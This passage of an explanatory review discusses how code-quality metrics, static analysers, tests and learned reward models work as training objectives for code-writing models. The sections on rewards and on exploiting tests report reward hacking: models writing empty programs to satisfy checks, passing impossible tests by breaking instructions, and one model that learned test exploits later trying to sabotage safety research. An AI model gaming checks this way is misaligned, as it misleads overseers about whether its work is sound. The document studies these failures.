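The table shows these measures for the three parcel functions. The volume calculation treats names and constants as operands, and keywords, symbols and pairs of brackets as operators. Other counting conventions give different numbers.

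| Measure | Lookup table | Tangled | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cognitive complexity | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Halstead volume | 59 | 164 | 160 |
| Maintainability Index (0 to 100) | 81 | 62 | 66 |

The lookup table has or ties for the best score in every row, even though it crashes when given a 2 kg parcel. Radon, a widely used Python tool, rates the table even more favorably, with a perfect index of 100, because Radon counts only arithmetic, comparison and logical operators and the table contains none.

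The two complexity measures separate the clear version from the tangled one. The tangled version's cognitive complexity of 7 comes from the loop (1), the `if` inside it (2), the `else` (1) and the last `if` (3). But the two functions have nearly the same volume, and their Maintainability Index scores differ by only four points, with most of that gap due to the tangled version's three extra lines. Microsoft's Visual Studio shows a green light for any index of 20 or more, so all three functions would get one.

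None of these formulas depends on what the names mean. Renaming `weight_kg` to `w` and `BASE_CHARGE` to `q` throughout the clear version would leave every number in its column unchanged.

### What the measures predict

A measure could fail on three small functions and still be useful on average. Researchers have tested this by checking whether code that scores as more complex has more faults or takes longer to understand.

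The main difficulty is that longer code contains more decisions and also more faults, because there is more of it. If code size had a correlation of 0.9 with complexity and 0.6 with faults, complexity would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with faults even if it caused none itself.

In 2001, Khaled El Emam and colleagues looked for this effect in a large telecommunications system written in C++. They studied measures of object-oriented design, such as how many other classes a class depends on. Several of these measures predicted which classes would have faults, as earlier studies had found, but none did after the researchers controlled for class size.

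Recent work on AI-written code suggests the same thing. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared human and AI-written functions in Python, Java and C. According to Kadam, its 787,562 pairs of functions show that complexity measures carry little information once size is controlled for. In an earlier comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), human-written Java functions had on average 1.5 to 1.9 times the cyclomatic complexity of AI-written ones, but they were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as long.

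Controlling for size can hide a real effect. The tangled parcel function is longer than the clear one partly because it is tangled, so some of the harm done by its structure would be attributed to its size. Even so, rewarding a model for low complexity largely means rewarding it for short code, and a model can shorten code by leaving things out. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions had about half the lines of human ones and a third to a half of the Halstead volume. They think the models omit error handling, edge cases and input checks, all of which an infusion pump needs.

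Cognitive complexity has somewhat better support. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined data from ten studies in which students or professional developers tried to understand code, covering 427 snippets and, by Kadam's count, about 24,000 ratings. People took longer to understand snippets with higher cognitive complexity and rated them as harder. Results were mixed on whether people also understood them less correctly. The measure seems to capture some of the effort of reading code, so it is a sensible way to find functions worth reviewing.

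Measures that supposedly track the same quality can also disagree. Kadam cites a study in which the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. This can happen because halving the number of lines raises the unscaled index by 16.2 × ln 2, or about 11.2, while each extra decision lowers it by only 0.23. If the volume stays the same, a rewrite that halves the lines and adds 48 decisions still raises the index. In the same study, systems of several cooperating models wrote code that had a high index but stopped working correctly when the requirements changed.

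*Static analysers*, tools that inspect code without running it, look for specific faults instead of computing a formula. Pylint reports likely errors and poor style in Python, while Bandit and CodeQL look for security holes. Their results also differ. In one comparison that Kadam reports, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of AI-written programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17% of them. In another, CodeQL detected only 27 of 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand. Training a model until CodeQL flagged nothing in its code would not have penalised it for the other 93.

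### Measuring programmers

Managers tried to use such measures to steer programmers long before anyone used them to train a model. In 1982, the managers of Apple's Lisa project asked programmers to fill in a weekly form reporting how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it about six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. His colleague Andy Hertzfeld recalls that Atkinson entered −2,000 on the form, and that the managers stopped asking him to fill it in a few weeks later.

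Robert Austin's book *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996) explains why such schemes go wrong. It builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks, but assumes that people also do some good work without being paid for it. Moderate incentives can therefore improve all their work, and only stronger ones make them neglect what isn't measured. Austin uses the term *dysfunction* for when the numbers keep improving while the organisation's real performance falls.

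Austin distinguishes between measuring people to motivate them and measuring work to learn about it. A team can use complexity scores to decide which functions to tidy first, and nobody gains by distorting them. If the same scores determine bonuses, programmers can split a function into arbitrary pieces until each scores below the limit. He warns that the two uses are hard to keep separate, because people measured for information may suspect that a manager will later judge them by the results.

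Tom DeMarco, a consultant who did much to popularise software measurement, later changed his mind about its importance. His 1982 book *Controlling Software Projects* opens with the line "You can't control what you can't measure." In a 2009 article in *IEEE Software*, he wrote that the line contains some truth but wrongly implies that control is what matters most. He compared two projects that each cost about $1 million. One produces software worth $1.1 million, so a small overrun wipes out the gain. The other produces software worth more than $50 million and would be a great success even at twice the cost. Strict control matters a great deal only for the first, and DeMarco asked why anyone was doing projects with so little to gain.

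DeMarco's point is about which projects to choose, so it doesn't show that code measures are invalid. Austin's point applies directly to training, because a reward exists to change behaviour, so any measure used as a reward is a motivating one.

### When a measure becomes the reward

The clearest failure comes from work on REAL, a training method. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao et al., 2025) describes how REAL rewards a model for passing tests and for writing code in which automatic checks find no security holes or type errors, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. Kadam reports that the researchers combined the two rewards because rewarding quality alone led to reward hacking. The model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which left the checks nothing to flag.

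One caveat to REAL's reported gains in quality is that Yao and colleagues measured them with the same detectors they used in the reward. They acknowledge that their security detectors rely on approximations and don't cover every type of weakness.

Robeyns and Aitchison tested a more elaborate reward in the GRPO study mentioned at the start. They wrote a library that runs several analysers, including Pylint, Bandit and Radon, and sorts the findings by severity. A finding counts for 0.5 if it is only informational, 1 if it is low, 2.5 if medium, 5 if high and 10 if critical. If the weighted findings add up to *W*, the quality score is 1/(1 + *W*). The whole reward is

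0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality,

where the format score checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code.

This reward gives correctness some weight, but too little to rule out REAL's failure. A well-formatted program that does nothing and triggers no findings scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7. A program that passes every test but has one medium finding scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5, or about 0.64. A fully working program scores higher than the one that does nothing only if its weighted findings total less than 1.5.

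The models in the experiment did not collapse in this way. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small open models on 200 Python problems, which they had an AI model generate because standard benchmark tasks were too simple to reveal differences in quality. For comparison, they also trained each model without the quality term. The table shows the results on problems not used in training.

| Model | Quality without the term | Quality with it | Correctness without the term | Correctness with it |
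|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality rose for all three models. OLMo passed over a quarter fewer tests, although the researchers conclude that correctness did not decline. OLMo's total reward still rose because the formula gives more weight to quality than to passing tests.

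To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed people pairs of programs written by the two Qwen models, without saying which model wrote which. The raters preferred the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is the best evidence so far that a reward computed from the text can produce code that people like better. The evidence is limited because the preferred Qwen model also wrote working code more often, and the raters did not compare programs from OLMo, where correctness had fallen.

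A reward based on a static analyser can even improve correctness. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (*Beyond Execution*, 2026) trained two diffusion models, which refine a whole program over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. They used the score from Pylint, a static analyser, as the only reward in one experiment and test results in another. A task counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed the tests. One model, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of the HumanEval benchmark after training on Pylint's score, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. On two other benchmarks the advantage was less than one percentage point, and the second model, Dream-Coder, benefited less.

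Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of the training tasks. DiffuCoder failed almost all of them at first, so nearly every attempt received zero reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal rewards. Pylint's score varied even among failing programs, and some of its warnings, such as those about undefined names, identify real bugs.

This success doesn't make it safe to optimize Pylint's score much harder. Pylint divides the number of problems it reports by the number of statements. Two style warnings in ten statements give a score of 8 out of 10, and adding ten statements that trigger no warnings raises it to 9.

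Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, combined tests with a *linter*, a static analyser that checks mainly for style and common mistakes. Their method penalises the words that triggered a warning, which gives the model more precise feedback than one score for the whole program. A small model went from solving 46% of tasks on the MBPP benchmark to solving 65%. But the researchers didn't remove the linter to see what it contributed, or measure whether the code became more readable.

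### A comparison at equal cost

Many other techniques use such measures without retraining the model, for example by showing it an analyser's warnings and asking for a revision. These techniques call the model several times, so some of their success may come from having more attempts. Kadam's review found that few studies control for this. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one targeted for improvement, so most would miss the kind of neglect that Austin describes.

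Kadam therefore reran ten techniques on four models and compared them with *best-of-n*, in which the model writes *n* programs and a rule picks one. The rule discards programs that fail the example tests in the task, weights the analyser's findings by importance, and picks the program with the lowest total. In the main comparison, each technique could call the model four times.

The most revealing technique, the analyser loop, shows the model up to three findings at a time from Pylint, Bandit and a third tool, and keeps a revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings. The table compares the loop with a single attempt and with best-of-4. "Issues" are maintainability problems per 1,000 lines, counted by SonarSource's analyser. "Judge" is a score from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability, given by the language model Claude Opus 5.5.

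| Model | Issues: single attempt | Issues: best-of-4 | Issues: loop | Judge: single attempt | Judge: best-of-4 | Judge: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

By the analyser's count, the loop's code had 61% to 64% fewer issues than code from a single attempt, and about half as many as the best of four independent attempts. Yet the judge rated the loop's code lower than the best-of-4 code on all four models. The judge did prefer the loop's code to a single attempt on three of the four models, so the loop did not make code worse in general.

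Kadam and a colleague rated the loop's code 0.14 points below best-of-4's on average, which is within the margin of error of about 0.26. Their ratings are therefore no evidence that removing half of the remaining issues made the code more readable. Yet in a sample of 440 programs from all the techniques, Kadam's ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues, which would suggest that removing issues one by one improves the code. The lack of a clear improvement fits causal Goodhart, since careful code has few issues for reasons that a quick fix to each issue doesn't reproduce.

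An instruction to write good code increased the number of issues per 1,000 lines by 4.0 to 7.1 on all four models when each technique had only one call. With four calls each, best-of-4 did at least as well as prompting, planning, self-criticism, a reviewing model and retrieved style guides in most comparisons, including those on measures that its selection rule did not use.

In a wider test, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Most did better than a single attempt, but only one beat best-of-*n* on its main target by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse by more than that margin. With 66 comparisons, one would expect about two such wins by chance. The security results show how a convenient measure can make a technique look better than it is. Of 29 techniques meant to make code safer, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-*n*, but only six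 produced more programs that both worked and were secure.

The study is a preprint by a single author and needs independent replication. Kadam's employer funded it, and the human raters were Kadam and Kadam's colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the code and was also one of the models tested, although GPT-6.1 Sol, a judge from another company, also rated the loop's code below best-of-4's for three of the four models. Most of the tasks were single Python functions, and the 66-technique test used a single model of moderate size.

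### Pairing quality with correctness

The usual reply to these failures is that a quality measure shouldn't be pursued alone. Kadam recommends giving programs credit for quality only if they pass tests, and then judging the results with a measure not used in training or selection.

The evidence supports the first half of this advice. In one study that Kadam reviews, Blyth and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to fix problems found by an analyser, but assigned a score of minus infinity to any revision that failed a test. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%. If Robeyns and Aitchison's reward also required programs to pass the tests, the empty program would receive no reward.

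Kadam also trained the two Gemma models with a reward for passing tests *and* having no findings. They did not end up writing empty code, and they left about a third fewer issues than the original models did with best-of-4. The judge rated their code at least as highly. Gemma 4 31B solved 88% of HumanEval+ tasks after this training, down from 96% for a single attempt by the original model, but there was no comparable loss on problems from programming contests held after the original model was trained. HumanEval+ is an old benchmark that the models may have seen before, so this drop is hard to interpret.

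However, a gate guarantees only that a program passes the gate's tests. The parcel lookup table passes both tests and scores at least as well as the clear version on every measure above. In another study from Kadam's review, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that the analyser CodeQL had accepted.

The choice of separate measure therefore matters, and an analyser from another vendor may not be independent enough. SonarSource's tool, which produced the issue counts in the table, also reads the reports of the tools that drive the loop, so part of the improvement in its counts is automatic. Attempts to break into the finished program, or ratings by people who don't know how it was produced, are much more independent checks.

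## Passing tests as the objective

When a reward combines quality with correctness, tests usually supply the correctness part. Often they supply the whole reward.

A team can turn test results into a number in two common ways. A pass-or-fail reward gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A fractional reward gives it the share of tests it passes. Suppose every program from one model passes 90% of its tests but never all of them, while another model writes a program that passes every test 80% of the time and one that passes no tests otherwise. The first model has the higher average under the fractional reward, 0.9 to 0.8, but the second has the higher average under the pass-or-fail reward, 0.8 to 0.

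Fractional rewards exist mainly because pass-or-fail feedback is sparse. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, this happens to a group of *n* independent answers with probability *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For groups of eight, that probability is 92% when the model succeeds on either 1% or 99% of attempts, and less than 1% when it succeeds on half. Once a model has mastered its training tasks, the tests therefore provide almost no signal for improving its code, even if the code is tangled.

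### The case for tests

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software. It recommends basing the reward on execution, meaning compilation and test results, whenever a project has usable tests. Running the tests takes little compute for small programs, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on a learned model that may drift during training.

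Tests also measure what the code does. An older alternative scores a program by how closely its text resembles a reference solution, but two correct programs can look completely different. Masud and colleagues would use such scores only to supplement test results, for example when almost every attempt fails. They also describe Posterior-GRPO, which gives a model credit for good reasoning only if the resulting code passes its tests.

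Rewarding code for passing tests works less well for large projects and security holes. Running a large project's tests can take a lot of computing power, and one system, SWE-RL, instead rewards similarity to a human fix. For security holes, tests are often missing or weak.

Some researchers think that what AI systems become good at depends largely on what can be checked automatically. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Coding with tests meets all three conditions. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he writes that models "spike" in ability around such tasks and remain surprisingly weak elsewhere. The AI researcher Jason Wei similarly predicts in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that AI will be much smarter at tasks whose results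 are easy to check.

If they are right, coding models should improve fastest at whatever the tests cover. Karpathy writes in his review that he has largely lost trust in benchmarks, because they are almost always tasks with automatic checks, and models are strongest at those tasks.

### What one more test changes

The three parcel functions all pass the two original tests. Here are their results with two more.

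| Test | Lookup table | Tangled | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg costs 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 kg costs 9 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 kg costs 7 | fail | pass | pass |
| −4 kg causes an error | pass | fail | fail |

The third test lowers the lookup table's reward to 0, or to 2/3 if the reward is fractional. Training now moves the model away from the lookup table, as a reviewer would want.

The fourth test, which requires an error for a negative weight, undoes this. The lookup table crashes on any weight it doesn't contain, so it produces the required error by accident, while the other two functions return a charge of 5. With all four tests, every function has a fractional reward of 3/4 and a pass-or-fail reward of 0. Requiring an error is reasonable, since a demanding reviewer would want one too. But the test should have required a specific error message, and the task should have mentioned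 negative weights.

A model could also pass the third test by adding one entry to its table. Choosing test inputs at random makes this much harder. If a function is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs, it passes *m* random tests with probability (1 − *e*)*ᵐ*. A table that covers 20 of the 30 whole-kilogram weights up to 30 kg will pass ten tests drawn at random from all 30 less than 2% of the time.

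No number of such tests will distinguish the tangled version from the clear one, because both return the same charge for every weight. Any reward that depends only on what a function returns will be the same for both. Better tests can fix errors in measuring correctness, but they can't make that reward depend on clarity.

### When tests mismeasure correctness

HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 small Python tasks, averaged 9.6 tests per task. One task was to write a function that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order, but the solution still passed every test.

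*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding such errors. It uses ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, makes many small changes to them, and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per task to 764.1. If those tests were random, a function that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass all of them about once in 2,000 times, compared with 90% of the time for ten tests.

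The new tests lowered pass rates across 26 models, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts a model had. They also changed some rankings. Two open models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT now beat it. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions turned out to be wrong.

The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues cut their collection to an average of 16.1 tests per task, partly by keeping the tests that had caught other models' mistakes, and found the smaller collection almost as effective.

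These models are long obsolete, but the problem also occurs in larger tasks than small exercises. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a project's code and a description of a problem that the project's programmers once fixed. After the model changes the code, a grader runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with older tests that should still pass. Ninety-three developers helped screen the tasks.

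OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions without it failed.
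- In 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. One human fix had solved three problems, but the task described only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the others are sound. It is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks were unusually hard.

Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026. If that system attempted all 500 tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, which OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Prior exposure to the tasks may explain some of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain tasks or their human fixes. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a better programmer would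 fail for not knowing that name.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken.

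This audit also found tests weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The true share could be higher, because the filter that chose tasks for review relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests are more likely to produce false successes than failures.

OpenAI audited benchmarks rather than training tasks, but training tasks drawn from project histories in the same way probably have similar flaws. If a test is so strict that every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO, and the team only wastes computing time. But if a test is too weak, training makes incomplete fixes more likely.

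Strict tests can also discourage good restructuring. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that now marks the benchmark as flawed, explains why its instructions tell models not to modify the tests. Otherwise, a model might reorganise the code soundly and still fail because it renamed a method or returned a different data structure. When tests depend on such details, models are rewarded for keeping the existing structure, whether or not it is good.

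### Exploiting the tests

So far the errors have been accidental. A model may also pass tests in ways that it has reason to know are wrong.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating instructions. The tests contradict the written instructions, which the models were told to follow, so any pass is a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short programming problems. In another SWE-bench set, with a different kind of contradiction, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

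More capable models generally cheated more often, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models are at least a year old. The tasks were also unusual because they were impossible to pass honestly, so these rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

Violation rates depended heavily on the conditions. On one set of short problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench set, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests from models nearly eliminated violations but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Other language models, asked to spot violations, caught 86% to 89% of them on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

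Learning to exploit tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to exploit tests in some of the company's real coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated situations, and even tried to sabotage safety research. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. They had taught the model about such exploits beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

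### Code that passes and still gets rejected

Suppose a model makes an honest attempt and its code passes every test. Would the people responsible for a project accept it?

In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers paid four active maintainers to review patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, and most of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged into the official code. The researchers didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

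The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The models' adjusted merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of about 35 points without the adjustment. After adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

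The maintainers rejected passing patches for three main reasons:

- the patch didn't properly solve the problem;
- it broke other code in the project;
- its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two reasons are correctness failures that the tests missed. Only the last concerns qualities that behavioural tests don't cover, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how much readability matters to maintainers.

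The balance between these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models. A higher test score therefore didn't always come with better code.

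The maintainers judged the human patches to be, on average, 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement behind the 68% figure seems to concern the last few changes. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers' strictness affects human and AI patches in the same proportion. The researchers also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable, and the models' scores still fell by roughly half.

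The researchers don't conclude from the gap that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, the problems were old, and the maintainers might have recognised patches that their projects had merged.

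The experiment covered three projects and a single benchmark, on which the human fixes changed an average of only 17 lines. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has several successors. The researchers found weak evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it disappeared when they considered only the models that were the best available when released.

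The researchers also counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In a small check, maintainers found a valid patch among the failures for only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests reject valid patches more often than that. If so, the true merge rates would be somewhat higher and the gap somewhat smaller.

### Do stronger models write better code anyway?

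Later models might close the gap without any change to the objective. Kadam had thirteen current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, write code with no special technique, and compared them. The table shows how closely several measures of quality follow correctness, defined as the share of problems solved from programming contests held after 1 July 2026.

| Measure | Correlation with correctness |
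|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
| Model judge's score for readability and maintainability | 0.90 |
| Security issues per 1,000 lines | −0.97 |
| Share of programs that work and are secure (CWEval) | 0.95 |
| Share of programs that work and survive attacks (BaxBench) | 0.97 |
| Efficiency (EvalPerf) | 0.22 |
| Efficiency (Mercury) | 0.15 |

The models that solve the most problems also write the cleanest code, with the fewest security warnings, though their code isn't noticeably faster. This is a serious objection to the idea that progress on tests must make everything else worse.

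However, part of the pattern is built into the measures. CWEval and BaxBench give no credit to a program that doesn't work. If exactly half of each model's working programs were secure, the share of programs that were both working and secure would correlate perfectly with the share that worked, even though no model was better at security than another. The count of security issues avoids this problem, but it comes from analysers that miss many real vulnerabilities.

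The gap between working and secure code remained large on tasks in whole projects. The SusVibes benchmark runs both functional and security tests. For each of the leading models, the share of tasks that passed the functional tests was 38 to 44 percentage points higher than the share that passed the security tests. By comparison, the loss from quality requirements on another benchmark, FrontierCode, was 1 to 8 points.

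However, on two project-level efficiency benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, scores correlated with correctness at 0.95 and 0.98. In these benchmarks, an agent has to make existing code faster, whereas EvalPerf and Mercury measure the speed of code written for ordinary tasks. Stronger models seem better at speeding up code when that is the task, but they don't seem to write faster code by default.

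A test suite can cover both security and speed. A team can test security by attacking the finished program, and speed by counting the processor instructions the program executes. In a study that Kadam cites, instruction counts varied by 0.03% between runs, compared with about 12% for timings. Adding such tests doesn't help distinguish the tangled parcel function from the clear one.

Some evidence goes against the general pattern. SonarSource found that a newer model passed more tests on Java assignments but wrote more severe bugs. In a related paper, the company found no direct correlation between models' pass rates and the number of issues in their passing solutions. Kadam classes the company's analysis as grey literature (work published outside academic channels) and notes that such industry data has weaker methodological guarantees.

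### Why the correlation doesn't make tests safe

Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that training on tests improves other qualities. Models differ in size, training data and how much their developers trained them on human preferences. Any of these could improve both correctness and clarity.

Suppose a model's test score equals its general ability plus the amount of training on tests, and the clarity of its code equals its general ability minus that amount.

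| Model | General ability | Training on tests | Test score | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Medium | 40 | 4 | 44 | 36 |
| Large | 60 | 6 | 66 | 54 |

Test scores and clarity have a correlation of exactly 1, but every unit of training on tests makes every model's code less clear. Without that training, the large model would score 60 on both. A team that saw only the last two columns might train harder on tests to get clearer code, which would make the code less clear.

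These numbers are invented, and training on tests may well improve clarity, perhaps because a model makes fewer mistakes when it writes code that it can follow. The comparison of thirteen models can't distinguish the two cases. A team also can't use the comparison's correlations in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee for correlated proxies, because the guarantee needs the correlation among programs written by a *single* base model.

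Better evidence would come from training one model only to pass tests, saving copies at several stages, and comparing the code each copy writes. To learn whether the code was becoming clearer, researchers would need to have people read it, or use a measure that predicts how those people would judge it.

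## Rewards learned from human judgements

People who can't define clear code can often pick the clearer of two functions. A developer can collect many such choices, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its scores as the objective. Nobody has to write down the criteria that Naur thought people could not state. This works only if people can recognise good code and the reward model still predicts their choices when another model is optimised for high scores.

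### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 is

P(1 over 2) = e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Suppose a reward model gives the clear parcel function a score of 1.0 and the tangled one 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a reviewer will prefer the clear version. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

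Training compares these predictions with what reviewers chose. The *loss* for one comparison is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's choice. It is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the reviewer picks the clear version, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the reviewer picks the tangled one. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss, so choices with a low predicted probability change it most.

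If nine out of ten reviewers prefer the clear version, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If all ten prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps scores small.

The size of a gap in scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose, not how much better one program is. Suppose 99 out of 100 reviewers prefer tidy indentation to ragged indentation, but only 60 out of 100 prefer a secure program to one with a subtle security hole, because the others don't notice the hole. The gaps are about 4.6 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average score, and tidying the indentation raises the score about eleven times as much as closing the hole.

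### One score for many raters

Suppose two thirds of a team always prefer terse code and the rest always prefer more explicit code. The formula gives terse code a lead of ln 2, or 0.69, the same lead it would give if everyone on the team chose terse code two times in three. A model trained heavily on this score will write terse code for everybody, including the third of the team that never wants it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as squeezing diverse, context-dependent values into a single uncalibrated number.

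A single score can even reverse a majority's preference. Suppose five maintainers compare the delivery firm's three designs. Three rank *plain* first, *configurable* second and *service* third. The other two rank *configurable* first, *service* second and *plain* third. Fitting the formula to every maintainer's choice on every pair gives *configurable* a score of 0.31, *plain* 0 and *service* −1.24, so *configurable* scores highest even though three of the five maintainers prefer *plain*.

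| Comparison | Maintainers who agree | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| *plain* over *configurable* | 60% | 42% |
| *plain* over *service* | 60% | 78% |
| *configurable* over *service* | 100% | 82% |

In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that fitting one score to people with different preferences amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Most of the maintainers prefer *plain* to both alternatives, but *configurable* gets the top score because it always beats *service*. Without *service* in the data, *plain* would have come first. This method therefore violates Arrow's condition that the group's order of two options should depend only on how people order those two.

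### A history of reward modelling, 2017 to 2022

The main early experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, but they met problems that also arise with code.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula. One task was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot trained on its scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

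People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies repeated the same sequence over and over.

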